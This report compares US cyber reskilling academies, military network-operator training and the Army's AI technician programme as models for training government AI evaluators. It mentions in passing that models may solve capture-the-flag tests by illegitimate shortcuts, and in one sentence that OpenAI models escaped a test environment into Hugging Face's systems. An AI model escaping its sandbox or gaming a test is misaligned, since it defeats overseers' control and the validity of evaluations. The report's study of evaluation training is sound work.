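The course ran from April to 14 July 2019. It began with a workshop at the Education Department, followed by 120 hours of online modules that assumed almost no knowledge. Students learned what a processor does, how it runs code, how data crosses a network and how to use the Linux operating system. They then took two of SANS's professional courses. One covered security essentials, and the class spent three weeks afterwards studying for the exam. The other taught attackers' techniques and how to respond to them, and it ended with a live capture-the-flag exercise, a kind of task evaluators now give to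 AI agents. A working security engineer held weekly calls with the class and answered questions one to one.

Agencies gave trainees time away from their normal duties. The workshop, the online modules and another 80 hours of exam preparation add up to about six working weeks, not counting the two professional courses. The academy was therefore close to full-time, although Suzette Kent, the federal chief information officer, told Federal News Network that students also had to make personal commitments to finish the studying.

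Each course led to a certificate from GIAC, the certification body that SANS founded. On the security essentials exam, 97% passed at the first attempt, with an average score of 88%. On the incident handling exam, the figures were 91% and 82%. These percentages come from a small group. One student had not yet sat the essentials exam, so 97% means 28 out of 29 people. Several people had probably not yet taken the incident handling exam when SANS did the count, because no number of passes out of 29 or 30 gives 91%, but 20 out of 22 does.

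SANS described both pass rates as above the industry standard. But it had picked these students with its own aptitude test, which people who sit the exams elsewhere don't have to pass, so the comparison is weak evidence about the teaching. The results are still impressive, because people who had started with, in one graduate's words, "minimal computer literacy" passed within three months exams that security professionals take. In the terms used for AI evaluation, they had reached something like the running level. They could use standard tools and recognise standard attacks, but none had yet handled a real incident.

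### Why the graduates did not become analysts

In March 2019 Kent said she wanted to place the graduates at agencies and see how they performed on the job, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy Kicks Off Program*. By August she was describing a more modest aim, which was to find out whether officials were interested, whether screening could identify the right ones and whether intensive teaching would work. She thought the answer to all three was yes.

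The graduates could not get cybersecurity jobs. The General Schedule ties pay to the grade of the post, and entry-level analyst posts generally sit below GS-12, so a graduate who took one would have had to accept a large pay cut. As FCW's *Lessons of the Cyber Reskilling Academy* explains, analyst posts at the graduates' own grades generally required a year's experience in the field. A 13-week course could not supply that. Some vacancies also required a college degree, which not every graduate had. Most federal cybersecurity jobs were in Washington, so graduates who lived elsewhere would have had to move.

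*Issues of Merit* (2020), a newsletter from the Merit Systems Protection Board, traces the pay problem to the principle of equal pay for substantially equal work, which Congress wrote into law in 1949 and has repeated since. As an exception, people whose jobs the government abolishes can move to a lower-graded post and keep their pay for a time. This did not cover the academy's students, because they had volunteered, so an official who was being laid off could have become an analyst on better terms than they could.

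MSPB contrasts this with systems in which rank belongs to the person, as it largely does in the military and the Foreign Service. People in these systems usually keep their pay when they change jobs but have less say over where they work and what they do. An agency that retrained mid-career staff on those terms would be asking them to give up some control over their careers.

Bill Hunt, chief enterprise architect at the Small Business Administration, thought the pay system was being blamed for a different problem. He argued on Twitter that nobody can learn cybersecurity in six weeks, according to FedScoop's *‘Rigid’ pay system blamed for Federal Cyber Reskilling Academy struggles*. The course was more than twice that long, but his objection still has force. If the graduates were beginners, an entry-level grade matched the work they could do, and an agency that put one straight into a GS-14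 analyst post would have had a senior analyst who had never handled an incident. The pay cut was also a real obstacle, since few people in mid-career will accept one. Protecting a graduate's pay for a year or two in a junior post would have met both objections, though it would have meant paying two people differently for the same work.

Counts of graduates who changed jobs vary, mainly because they count different things. In autumn 2019 Jason Gray, the Education Department's chief information officer, told Federal Times that two people were going through background checks for a related job and one was on a detail, a temporary assignment to another office. Government Executive's *Merit Board Offers Advice to Fix Reskilling Program* (2020) reported in January that nobody had moved to a new job. Two months later, in WorkScoop's *Federal CIO Kent announces jobs tailored to cyber reskilling graduates*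 (2020), Kent put the figure at "a third" of graduates. Her figure includes graduates who applied their training in their existing jobs, so it is not a placement rate.

### What two graduates took back to their jobs

Reporters met two graduates at a briefing with Kent in August 2019, about five weeks after the course ended. Mary Gabriel bought ships for the Coast Guard, and more and more of her projects had cybersecurity requirements. Before the course, she had not understood where they came from or why they mattered. Afterwards, she could ask better questions about them and decide which deserved resources first. She was not using the hands-on skills, and she had looked for an analyst post at her grade but could not find one. She thought her best chance was to stay in programme management and move closer to security work.

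Shannon Riley worked in the Education Department's privacy office, which handles data breaches with the security operations centre, the team that monitors the department's networks. The academy taught her what that team could see and investigate. She told Nextgov (*Cyber reskilling grads grow skills*) that she could use this knowledge every week. She also hoped to improve her office's response to incidents, and had no immediate plans to leave.

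Both women had become better judges of other people's technical work without needing a new grade or employer. They had also gained some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. But they may not be typical, since OMB presumably did not invite its most disappointed graduates to meet the press. Max Shuftan, who directed SANS's talent programme, told FedTech that some graduates were still budget or policy analysts and had no way to use their new skills.

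The two groups may have differed only in the jobs they already had. Security was part of both Gabriel's and Riley's work before they applied. A budget analyst whose job didn't involve security earned two certificates and returned to the same work. The academy selected people for aptitude, and its training might have been put to more use if it had also asked applicants how they would apply it in their jobs.

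### The second cohort

The academy's second class began on 8 July 2019, before the first had finished. A different company, Comtech, taught it and changed how students were assessed. Press reports describe the students as IT professionals, although the CIO Council says the class was open to all federal employees, including those in IT.

| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2019 | April to 14 July | 8 July to 20 September |
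| Applicants | 1,517 | 600 |
| Places | 30 | 20 |
| Background | No IT specialists or computer scientists | Mostly or entirely IT staff |
| Trainer | SANS | Comtech |
| Main evidence of skill | Two certificate exams | Hands-on tests before and during the course |
| Moves into security posts | None by January 2020 | 20%, according to Comtech |

Comtech screened applicants on 44 characteristics covering aptitude, attitude and career interests. FedScoop's *As the Cyber Reskilling Academy’s second cohort moves on, trainers reflect* reports that Comtech wanted people who were committed to accuracy, but not so much that they never finished an assignment. Each student took a practical test at the start, to set a baseline, and five more during the eight weeks of teaching, none with multiple-choice questions. In one test, a student might be told that a hacker had got into a system, and have to work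 out what happened before the breach and find the piece of data the hacker had used.

Nineteen of the 20 finished, and 16 of the 19 ended in a higher tier of experience than they started in. This is better evidence of practical skill than a certificate because it compares what people could do before and after the course. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the test format, and there was no comparison group. Comtech, which hoped to sell the course to other agencies, also did the scoring.

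Comtech's 20% is about four of its 19 graduates, selected for security posts in their own agency or another. That is still better than the first cohort's result. IT staff were more likely to have the experience that vacancies required and less likely to face a drop in grade. They may also have had less reason to move, since many could take on security duties in their existing jobs. Because the group was small and had a different trainer and course, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to background.

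### Details, rotations and data courses

OPM and the CIO Council tried to solve the experience problem with temporary assignments. In October 2019, an OPM official described a plan for graduates to spend nine months working in agencies' IT offices, according to Federal News Network's *OPM to launch job rotation program for cyber reskilling academy graduates*. With the three months of training, this would add up to the year of experience specified in vacancies, although it is unclear whether agencies would have counted classroom time. The official wanted to move quickly so that the graduates' skills would not go stale.

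The first job openings for graduates appeared in March 2020, eight months after the first class graduated. Nextgov's *Agencies Post Opportunities for Reskilling Academy Grads* listed nine, most with several positions, at the Department of Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Most involved policy or security assessment. CISA, for instance, sought cyber policy and strategy planners at GS-12 to GS-15. These jobs suited the graduates' grades but made little use of their training in investigating break-ins. Any qualified federal employee could apply, and the posts were temporary, so a graduate could gain experience and still have no job to move into when the post ended.

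The government also tried retraining staff in data work, through a pilot led by the National Science Foundation. Volunteers from ten agencies were to train as data analysts or data scientists on Udacity, an online learning platform. Dorothy Aronson, the foundation's chief information officer, told Federal News Network in 2019 that many people wanted to take part, but a survey found they lacked the basic skills to start either course. She thought some might need training in basic logic. The academy had dealt with this problem by rejecting 98% of applicants and giving the rest 120 hours of groundwork. If an agency opens an online course to every volunteer, many of them will probably not be ready for it.

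In 2020 OMB, the CIO Council and the Chief Data Officers Council started a six-month programme in data analysis, based on one at the Census Bureau. It was upskilling, meaning that participants learned new methods for their existing occupations, so the grade problem did not arise. The programme also produced a guide for agencies that want to run it themselves. Aronson came to think gradual change like this might work better than complete reskilling.

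The organisers' verdicts were mixed. Aronson called the academy "a beautiful experiment" that would lead to the next one, but admitted that the graduates could not get hired. Gray thought it amazing that people from outside IT had earned industry certificates in three months. Kent mainly regretted that the government had not done more to find the graduates suitable roles. She also criticised the hiring rules, saying that in such a fast-changing field she would prefer someone with a certificate from the last two years to someone with a ten-year-old degree.

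Cost was also a problem. The CIO Council paid for the first cohort, while agencies paid for travel and lost much of each participant's work for three months. Kent acknowledged that the cost was more than agencies normally had for training, and that some had very small budgets. Even so, when the academy had trained only about 50 people, the president's 2021 budget proposal aimed to reskill some 400,000 federal employees in cybersecurity, data science and other technical fields.

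### CISA's Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy

The same budget proposal gave CISA a leading role, including its own reskilling academy, according to GovLoop's *Upskilling and Reskilling the Workforce for the Future* (2020). CISA now runs the Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy, and Comtech, which taught the second cohort in 2019, helps provide the course material. By May 2024 CISA had reached the 11th and 12th cohorts of its three-month, full-time analyst course.

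CISA's *Federal Cyber Defense Skilling Academy Pathways* describes a programme that has dropped much of the 2019 design. Courses are entirely online and run from eight to five, Monday to Friday, for four to 12 weeks. Full-time federal employees of any grade and occupation can apply. CISA recommends prior knowledge for each course but does not require it. Instead of taking an aptitude test, applicants submit a form signed by their supervisor. Applications close once a course reaches 30 people. Students who finish get a voucher for a certification exam.

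The page lists ten sessions for the 2026 financial year. At 30 people each, they offer about 300 places, ten times the size of the first cohort in 2019. The academy was still running in spring 2026, with courses scheduled into late summer. CISA's *Cyber Training Updates* (2026) shows that some sessions had been postponed, including an incident response course moved from February to May and a systems security course moved from March to June.

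It is much harder to tell what the courses have achieved. CISA's *Supervisor and Applicant Approval Form* (2025) counts a student who misses four or more days of a four-week course as not having completed it, so the agency ought to know how many people finish. But its course pages and bulletins list only dates and places, not how many people graduated, passed or changed jobs. They also include no promise of a new post afterward. In effect, CISA now trains people to stay in their current jobs, which avoids the grade problem but abandons the original aim of filling analyst vacancies.

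Three of the ten sessions offer a four-week course on artificial intelligence and machine learning, which CISA recommends for people with a firm grounding in IT and security. It teaches them to build generative AI applications and explains how several types of model work. That would be useful background for an evaluator, but CISA's description does not mention testing models.

### From security analysts to AI evaluators

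The academy had advantages that a similar scheme for AI evaluators would lack. The government had already published a framework describing what a cyber defense analyst does, employers recognised the certificates, and agencies had vacancies. AI evaluation has no comparably settled job description or exam. A generalist who finished an evaluation course would have to persuade a hiring manager that the course was a worthwhile qualification and that the agency needed an evaluator.

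The lack of settled posts could help with grades, however. The General Schedule grades a post by its duties, responsibilities and required qualifications, so an agency creating an evaluator's job has some choice over what goes into it. A benefits agency could combine senior casework with testing the AI tools that handle cases. A caseworker could move into that post at her own grade, because her existing experience would count towards the job. Gabriel was looking for a similar post in the Coast Guard and had to hope one would turn up. UK AISI's technical allowance is another option, since it pays for scarce skills without changing the underlying grade. But if agencies required a year's experience of evaluating AI, they would rule out almost all of their own staff and favour people from the companies whose models they want to test.

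Comtech's practical tests would transfer better to AI evaluation than the certificates. A trainer could give students a finished evaluation that contains a fault, such as a scorer that lets the model mark its own answers, and ask whether the result can be trusted. Students could take one such test before the course and another after, and a manager could understand the results without having heard of the training company.

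An evaluation course for generalists would also need an equivalent of the academy's 120 hours of groundwork. Running evaluations takes some Python and statistics, and few volunteers in the Udacity pilot arrived with such skills. Reading evaluations requires less, and Gabriel and Riley also got the most from their training at that level. A procurement official who learns to question a supplier's test results can use that skill on her next contract.

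Security training may be more directly useful for detecting when a model has solved a capture-the-flag exercise by an illegitimate shortcut, because someone who has solved such exercises by hand is better placed to notice. Graduates of CISA's courses in incident response and vulnerability analysis are therefore plausible recruits, and they would have much less to learn than the academy's first class did.

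Any of these people would need to keep up with the field. Federal News Network reported in 2019 that even maintaining the security certificates would be a challenge because agencies spend so little on training. The networking and operating system basics that the academy taught have changed slowly since then, but methods of testing AI models can become outdated within months.

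## Training military network operators: one to three years

The Federal Cybersecurity Reskilling Academy spent three months teaching generalists to recognise attacks on a network. The US military takes between one and nearly three years to train some of its own people as Interactive On-Net Operators, who work inside networks by hand. Their training is a useful comparison for AI red-teaming because the skill is adversarial and most of the trainees are technicians already in service.

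An operator uses specialised software to collect or change information on a computer network, which can be an adversary's. U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, considers the job one of its three critical roles, according to *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

### From technician to operator

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Interactive ON-NET (ION) Operator Certification Program* (2025) describes the route most clearly. Only cyber warfare technicians can apply. They need a record of sustained superior performance, a top secret clearance and a polygraph test, and the programme manager then screens them for technical ability. Applicants must also be within 18 months of their next change of posting, so the Navy trains people between jobs and no unit loses a technician halfway through a tour. The wait can be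 long, since the Navy advises sailors to start the process 15 to 18 months before they are due to move.

Trainees take a six-week preparatory course, then six months of basic offensive operations, then 11 months of further operator training. This adds up to about a year and a half, and the Navy allows up to two years. The courses lead only to basic certification. The Navy wants each operator to earn a further qualification by the end of a first tour of about three years, so reaching that standard may take five years from the first class. A commander can ask the Navy to withdraw the credential from anyone who fails to qualify on the job.

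GAO found that training and certification took from one to nearly three years across the services. The top of that range probably reflects Air Force officers, who can go straight from initial cyber training into the operator courses and spend about three years in training altogether. Enlisted airmen may do a three-year posting in a cyber unit before the operator courses.

Army, Air Force and Marine Corps officials put the cost of this training at $220,000 to $500,000 a person, excluding travel. GAO could not produce its own estimate because the price varies with the contract and the number of students. At recent exchange rates, the low figure is roughly what UK AISI spends in a year on one of its best-paid technical specialists, and the high figure is more than twice that, so training existing staff to this depth is not a cheap substitute for hiring.

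Duplicated courses can raise the cost of training. The Defense Department had put the Army in charge of a joint course for cyber defence analysts, but GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) found that each service was teaching its own. The same could easily happen if every ministry wrote its own AI evaluation course.

### What experienced people could skip

GAO's *DOD Training* (2019) covers a wider group, the 133 teams of operators, analysts, linguists and other specialists that Cyber Command and the services built between 2013 and 2018. Their training has four phases. First, each service gives recruits basic training in an occupation. Individuals then take foundational courses for their role on a team. An intelligence analyst, for example, had to take 14 of these courses. Next, the team trains together and demonstrates its skills in an exercise or real operation. Further training maintains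 those skills.

People with relevant experience could ask a board of experts to excuse them from some of those courses. The board considered about 700 requests between September 2013 and April 2018, and about 85% of applicants received at least one exemption. It granted more than 1,400 exemptions from about 90 courses, an average of two to three per successful applicant, though some people had asked for as many as 16.

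Most of the commonly skipped courses were short. The most frequent exemption was from a four-week orientation to Cyber Command, the intelligence agencies and their partners. Others were from one-week courses on subjects such as the fundamentals of networks and operating systems. About 50 people skipped an eight-week course on understanding and navigating the digital environment. People who started with an adjacent skill therefore seem to have saved weeks, or perhaps a few months, of a much longer process.

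This evidence is limited because the people who applied presumably thought they had a good case, and GAO gives no figures on how they performed afterwards. Cyber Command had also failed to list the tasks that each foundational course covered. The services were about to take over some exemption decisions, and without these lists they could not judge consistently whether someone's experience matched a course.

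The Navy's programme manager can now excuse an operator candidate from the six-week preparatory course, but the candidate must still take the aptitude test that goes with it. A course in AI evaluation could similarly let a government statistician skip the classes on confidence intervals, and an IT security officer the ones on sandboxes, if they first passed a practical test.

### Filling the teams quickly

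Cyber Command announced in May 2018 that all 133 of its teams had reached full operational capability, meaning each could perform its mission as designed. By November, many teams no longer had enough trained people to meet the command's readiness standards.

GAO blames the target that senior leaders set for the command, which was to get every team to that milestone by 1 October 2018. They ranked this above readiness, which requires enough trained people on all the teams at the same time. The services moved some personnel between teams, which weakened the teams they left. Security clearances took a long time, and operations left teams little time to train. The command has since started to track individuals as they move and has told teams to report on their readiness instead of on interim milestones. GAO saw some improvement in the quarterly reports and made no recommendation on this point.

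A government that promised a set number of AI evaluators by a set date could make the same mistake, especially if it lent a few capable people to several agencies in turn.

Headcounts can be misleading even when nobody is being moved between jobs. In 2021 the Army had filled 98% of its posts for enlisted cyber operations specialists, who can do eight jobs for Cyber Command. But Command officials told GAO that three of the eight, all of high value, were critically understaffed. An agency that counts "AI specialists" without recording who can read, run or design evaluations would miss the same kind of shortage.

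### Why employers hesitate to pay for training

The economist Gary Becker distinguished in the 1960s between general training, which makes a worker more productive for any employer, and specific training, which does so only for the employer who provides it. His argument starts from what an employer gains and pays. Suppose a trainee's work during training is worth MP and the wage is W, while the training costs C. Let G be the employer's later gain, the total by which the trainee's work will be worth more than the pay, discounted to today's value. The employer breaks even when

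MP + G = W + C.

If the training is general and employers compete for workers, a trained worker can earn the full value of their work elsewhere. The original employer has to match that wage, so G is zero and W = MP − C. Trainees therefore pay for their own general training by accepting lower wages while they learn. If the training is specific, no other employer will pay extra for it, so the original employer can expect a gain later and is willing to bear some of the cost.

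Operators' training is partly specific to the military and partly general. Experience with the military's own tools and procedures is worth little to other employers, and a private company can't legally break into a foreign network. But a person who can do so is also very good at testing a bank's defences, with the bank's permission. Army officials told GAO that officers had sometimes taken a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars and left the military soon after certifying. Trainees couldn't pay for the general part through lower wages, because they do little useful work while in class and Becker's formula would make their pay negative.

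Many of the skills used in AI evaluation are general in Becker's sense. Inspect, statistics and red-teaming are as useful to an AI company as to a ministry. Knowledge of the government's own work, such as which errors in a benefits decision do the most harm, is specific. The skills of a caseworker who learns to test casework tools are more specific to government than those of an engineer who learns to attack frontier models, so other employers have less reason to poach her.

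### Service obligations

The military keeps people after training by imposing a service obligation, a minimum period they must serve, which gives it time to benefit from the training. The table shows the officials' cost range divided by the length of the obligation in 2022, assuming the range applies to all four services.

| Service | Obligation after operator training, 2022 | Training cost per year of guaranteed service |
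|---|---|---|
| Navy | 3 years | $73,000–167,000 |
| Air Force | 3 years | $73,000–167,000 |
| Army, enlisted | About 2.4 years | $92,000–208,000 |
| Army, officers | About 1.88 years | $117,000–266,000 |
| Marine Corps | None; about 13 months left on the original term | $203,000–462,000 |

The Army figures are GAO's estimates. Army officers owed three days of service for each day of a course, up to six years. An obligation of 1.88 years, or 687 days, implies a course of 229 days, about seven and a half months. Certification takes at least a year, so the formula leaves out much of the time involved. The Army also had trouble enforcing the obligation, because its regulations did not list the operator course and career counsellors lacked the information to calculate how much service was owed.

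All four services now have clear rules on how long trained operators must serve, and GAO has marked its six recommendations as implemented. In January 2023, the Marine Corps created an obligation of up to 36 additional months of service, for a total of 60. The Army revised its regulation for officers in August 2023 and had issued an interim rule for enlisted soldiers by February 2024. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had also started tracking people by the job they do for Cyber Command. Under the Navy's 2025 rules, sailors serve 60 months, with up to 24 in training and 36 in the job. The U.S. Code sets a separate minimum of eight years after training for Marine officers who enter cyberspace operations directly. In 2022, Marine officials had put the figure for cyberspace officers at six years.

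Service obligations may discourage applicants. Army officials said that two other cyber jobs, which soldiers enter from elsewhere in the Army, attracted few applicants partly because they carried an extra 36 months of service. But one was 96% staffed in 2021. The other was 54% staffed, but it is a warrant officer post, and the Army was short of warrant officers generally.

The services also spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021. Army officials estimated that replacing a certified operator cost about $400,000, while the bonus for keeping one was $92,000 spread over six years. Some recipients would have stayed anyway, but on these figures the bonus pays for itself if about one in four stays because of it. The services still had trouble keeping cyber personnel.

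### Could a civil service do the same?

A soldier who leaves without permission before the end of a service obligation commits an offence, whereas a civil servant can resign, and the employer can only make leaving expensive.

Section 4108 of title 5 of the US Code already requires federal officials whose training exceeds a minimum length set by their agency to agree in writing to stay with that agency for at least three times as long as the training lasted. Those who resign early must repay the additional expenses of the training. The Army uses the same multiple. Thirteen weeks of full-time study would commit a civilian to 39 weeks of service, and a year and a half would mean four and a half years, longer than the Navy's tour. The agency does not normally collect the debt from someone who moves to another part of the government. This exception makes sense for AI evaluators because a trained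 official who leaves a benefits agency for CAISI is still testing models for the public.

The government also commits people to service before they join. CyberCorps, a federal scholarship program, pays for students' cybersecurity degrees, and in return they work in government for as long as the scholarship lasted. If they don't, the scholarship becomes a loan.

Repayment is a weak deterrent because the amount owed is likely to be small. "Additional expenses" covers a course fee more naturally than the salary an official draws while away from work, and for a three-month course the salary is likely to be much larger. An AI company that wanted a trained evaluator could pay off a $10,000 fee as part of a signing bonus. Longer agreements would be harder to buy out but would also discourage good applicants, as the Army suspected its own did. An agency would also have to offer a job that used the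 training, because requiring a budget analyst to stay for nine months does the public little good if she spends them working on budgets.

Bonuses may be more practical. Federal agencies can pay a retention incentive, normally up to 25% of basic pay, to an employee with unusually high or unique qualifications who would otherwise be likely to leave. On a $100,000 salary, that is up to $25,000 a year, compared with about $15,000 a year for the Army's operators. It would not match an AI company's offer, but it might be enough to keep an official who likes the work.

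### Is testing AI models easier?

Network operations look harder to learn than AI evaluation, and mistakes are more dangerous. An operator on an adversary's live network may get only one chance, and a mistake can reveal the operation. An evaluator normally works in a sandbox and can rerun a failed test, paying only for the computing. If that is the main difference, one to three years of training is too long for most evaluators.

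Operators also spend some of their training time waiting. Army officials described long breaks between courses and delays between nomination and the first class. A civilian programme could be considerably shorter without teaching less if it ran its courses back to back and its trainees did not need a top secret clearance.

The objection is strong for people who will run existing tests, and almost decisive for those who will only read results. It is weaker for red-teamers who invent their own attacks, as UK AISI's do, because their work is closer to an operator's. An official with a background in IT security might need a year or more of practice to do that work unsupervised. The work is also not always safe, as when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment into Hugging Face's systems.

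Evaluators also get less feedback on their mistakes. An operator who fails to get into a network usually knows it, but a badly designed evaluation still produces a score, which may look plausible, so someone else has to check the evaluator's work. Cyber Command had difficulty with such checks too. Its own assessors judged about half the teams, and the services judged the rest at their own exercises, sometimes using assessors from the same chain of command as the team. Command officials told GAO they intended to certify assessors from every service to a common standard, so that a Navy assessor could judge an Army team.

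## Training soldiers as AI technicians: the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University

In 2020 the US Army began training some of its own people as AI technicians, a job it had barely defined. The course lasted 16 weeks at first and later 32, far less than the one to three years it takes to train a network operator. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh teaches it for the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C), which is near the campus and builds AI tools for the rest of the Army. *AI Technicians* (Savelka, Kultur and colleagues, 2025) describes the first four years, in which the programme trained 59 people. Savelka and colleagues developed the course with Army money, so they are judging their own work, but they collected more evidence about their trainees than the cybersecurity academy did.

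Technicians work between the engineers who build AI systems and the soldiers who use them. They set up the computing, prepare the data, fit AI into existing software and keep it running. All the trainees already worked for the Army, and their education ranged from high school to a graduate degree. They studied full-time and in person, and each class took all its courses together.

### Six courses and a capstone project

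The uses in the last column of this table are inferences from what the courses teach, because the Army did not design them for evaluators.

| Course | What trainees learn | Possible use in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Administrator | Setting up and monitoring rented computing, storage and networks | Running large tests without losing track of machines or costs |
| Cloud DevOps | Automating the testing and release of software | Repeating a test whenever a supplier changes its model |
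| Practical Programming with Python | Programming from the basics, starting with variables and loops | Writing and changing tests in Inspect |
| Data Engineer | Collecting, transforming and securing data | Building datasets and checking them for faults |
| AI Practitioner | Building AI into software, maintaining it and evaluating the result | Evaluation itself |
| Cloud Native | Building software from small services that run in containers, which are isolated packages | Building sandboxes |

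The number of courses grew as the Army expanded the job. In 2020 it wanted an "AI Cloud Technician" to provide and maintain the computing that AI systems run on. Over the next few years it added data work and support for AI developers to the role.

Each course consists mainly of projects that use real data and tools. Before a project, trainees study worked examples of the skills they will need and receive some starter code so they can concentrate on the important part. They can get feedback on partial solutions from an automatic grader as often as they want. When they finish, they write about how they solved the problem and comment on their classmates' accounts. Trainees therefore spend much of the course fixing things that don't work, as evaluators do in their jobs.

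The second semester, which the university added in the fourth year, includes a 16-week capstone project. Trainees define a system's requirements and design it, prepare the data and develop a model, deploy the model, and finally evaluate and redeploy it. They meet their mentors every week and present their work to their teachers and AI2C staff in the middle and at the end of each phase. The capstone also introduces them to the centre's current projects and their future colleagues.

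According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Technicians* page, which is more recent than the paper, the course lasts eight months and has parallel tracks in cloud computing and data science, and 83 military personnel have completed it in five years. If the paper counted people in the same way, the fifth class had 24 members.

### What the tests showed

The university tested trainees' knowledge and skills at the start and end of each semester, with questions based on that year's learning objectives. In the three most recent of the four classes, scores rose during each semester. Starting and final scores also rose from one year to the next.

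Overall course scores became more consistent too. In the first class they ranged from just above 70, the pass mark at the time, to 100. The fourth class had the highest median and the narrowest spread. Savelka and colleagues attribute this to better teaching and better selection, but the figures can't show how much each contributed.

AI2C chose the first class "somewhat randomly", to represent the range of people in the Army. For later classes, it looked for people who were likely to do well on the course and in the job that followed. Teaching can't affect a test that people take on their first day, so the rise in starting scores mostly reflects whom the Army picked. The content also grew harder and changed every year, so scores from different years aren't on the same scale.

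The first class may be the most useful example for a government deciding which of its staff to train. Its members came closest to a cross-section, and even the lowest score was a pass. But they took the shortest and easiest version of the course, and the scores may exclude people who dropped out. Trainees could also ask the automatic grader for help repeatedly, so a high project score shows that they could do the work with that help, but not necessarily alone.

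The university also measured self-efficacy, or trainees' confidence that they could do particular tasks. It rose during each term, though less in the fourth class than in earlier ones. Savelka and colleagues suggest that the trainees were strained by taking the capstone and the difficult Cloud Native course at the same time. They had also started out more confident, which left less room for improvement. Neither explanation is much evidence about their skill, and a drop in confidence can even be a good sign in an evaluator who has just learned how many ways a test can go wrong.

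Supervisors would be the best source of evidence on how well the training fitted the job. The university held focus groups with them once each class had settled into work. It also asked the trainees when they finished and, where possible, again a few months into their jobs. Savelka and colleagues leave the details of these discussions for later papers, so their published results are mostly test scores. They have no long-run data on graduates' careers or job performance, and they call for studies to collect it. The university claims "superior knowledge retention" compared with traditional classrooms on its web page, but the 2025 paper includes no classroom group for comparison.

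### How little of the course concerns evaluation

Evaluating AI systems appears in only two places, as one topic in the AI Practitioner course and as part of the capstone's last phase. If the four phases are equally long, the last takes four of the 32 weeks, and trainees spend some of that time redeploying their system. The course descriptions don't mention red-teaming.

The designers seem to have considered evaluation a subject for people with more training. Savelka and colleagues list "formal evaluation protocols", along with statistics and machine learning algorithms, among the usual topics of courses for scientists and engineers, the two groups above technicians in their scheme. The Pentagon's AI office takes a broader view. Its list of AI-related tasks for the workforce potentially includes selecting, curating and evaluating models, according to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025),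 a study of a short AI course for robotics trainees. The study gives the example of a trainee who notices that an image recognition system is failing because its training data came from a different environment. People who operate equipment are well placed to do this modest kind of evaluation.

The capstone also teaches a different kind of evaluation from that done at an institute like UK AISI. Trainees check whether a system they built does what its users asked for. They know what data went into it, and they can change it. Someone testing a company's frontier model usually knows neither the data nor the training method, and has to work out what the model can do from its behaviour.

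Graduates would still have a good start as evaluators because they can program, handle data and build the isolated environments that tests run in, the parts of running an evaluation that generalists find hardest. They would need to learn some statistics and how tests of language models go wrong. A few weeks of teaching followed by supervised practice might be enough to bring them to the running level, although nobody seems to have tried it with this group.

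The Army is also training other people, in much less time, to build AI tools. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) describes a 48-hour elective at the Army's staff college, where 130 students learned how language models work and then built AI agents for their next units. Nearly two-thirds had little or no experience of using AI in operations. Those agents will need testing before a unit relies on them, ideally by someone other than the officers who built them.

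### Why the graduates had jobs

Unlike graduates of the cybersecurity academy, who had no posts to move into, the Army's technicians had jobs at AI2C. Soldiers who finish the programme are assigned there for 24 to 36 months to build AI products for the rest of the Army, according to *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* (Chapman, 2022). Chapman reports that 16 technicians graduated in the second class and that the programme lasts 12 months. Teaching took 16 weeks at the time, so the 12 months may include some of the settling-in period.

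AI2C paid for the training, helped to design it, chose the trainees and employed them afterwards, so it had good reason to make sure that the training matched the work. It also didn't need certificates to prove that its recruits were competent, because its staff had already watched them present their projects.

Military rank also helped, because a sergeant could become a junior technician without the pay cut that stopped many of the academy's graduates.

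The programme can't grow much faster than AI2C's need for staff. It takes 15 to 25 soldiers a year, and they use their skills only at AI2C until their tours there end. A civil service could copy the arrangement if a central institute trained officials from other departments, employed them for two years and then sent them back. The departments would have to wait nearly three years for their evaluators and keep suitable posts open for them.

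Savelka and colleagues acknowledge that the full-time, in-person format is expensive and that other organisations may be unable to afford it. They don't give a cost per trainee. For a civilian agency, the largest cost would probably be eight months of an official's salary.

### The two-year master's degree

The Army also sends people to Carnegie Mellon for a master's degree through the AI Scholars programme. The first class started in August 2020 with 20 officers and five Army civilians (U.S. Army, *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars*, 2020). They studied data science or data engineering, and all 25 graduated in 2022.

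One of the civilians, Blaine Perry, had been a flight test engineer at the Army's Redstone Test Center in Alabama. He moved his family to Pittsburgh, though all but the last semester was online because of the pandemic. *RTC engineer participates in artificial intelligence scholars program* (Barnett, 2023) reports that he returned to Redstone as its first chief data scientist. His case shows that a test organisation can put an employee's training to use if it has a job in mind for him, but it is only one case, and the Army chose to publicise it.

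The Army promoted four of the seven scholars recently considered for promotion to major on the normal schedule, compared with more than 80% of captains generally. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, who was in the second class, reported this in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He puts the cost of educating each scholar at over $350,000, including pay and benefits during the degree. Scholars owe at least five years of service after graduating, so the cost is about $70,000 for each guaranteed year.

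He says the result was no statistical anomaly, but the numbers alone don't establish that. If each scholar had an 80% chance of success, four or fewer of the seven would succeed about 15% of the time. His explanation of the cause is more convincing.

The Army considers captains for promotion to major about four and a half years after they become captains. In that time they are supposed to complete six months of military education and at least 12 months in a key developmental role, such as commanding a company. The master's degree takes two years, and the AI2C tour that follows takes another two. Together these take at least five and a half years, a year more than captains have.

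The way officers are rated at AI2C makes promotion harder. Promotion usually depends on at least three ratings of "Most Qualified", which a senior officer can give to no more than half of the people they rate. Graduates of the Army's other scholarship programmes go to different units, while the AI Scholars all go to AI2C and compete with one another. At least half of a group of very able officers therefore get a lower rating, which promotion boards read as below average.

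Fairbank supports the programme, and his own career suggests a way round the problem. The Army let him leave AI2C after one year, and he was commanding a rifle company when he wrote the article. He wants the Army to offer everyone the same flexibility. The logistics branch has already changed its rules so that work as a data engineer or analyst counts as a key developmental role, and two scholars from other branches have transferred to logistics.

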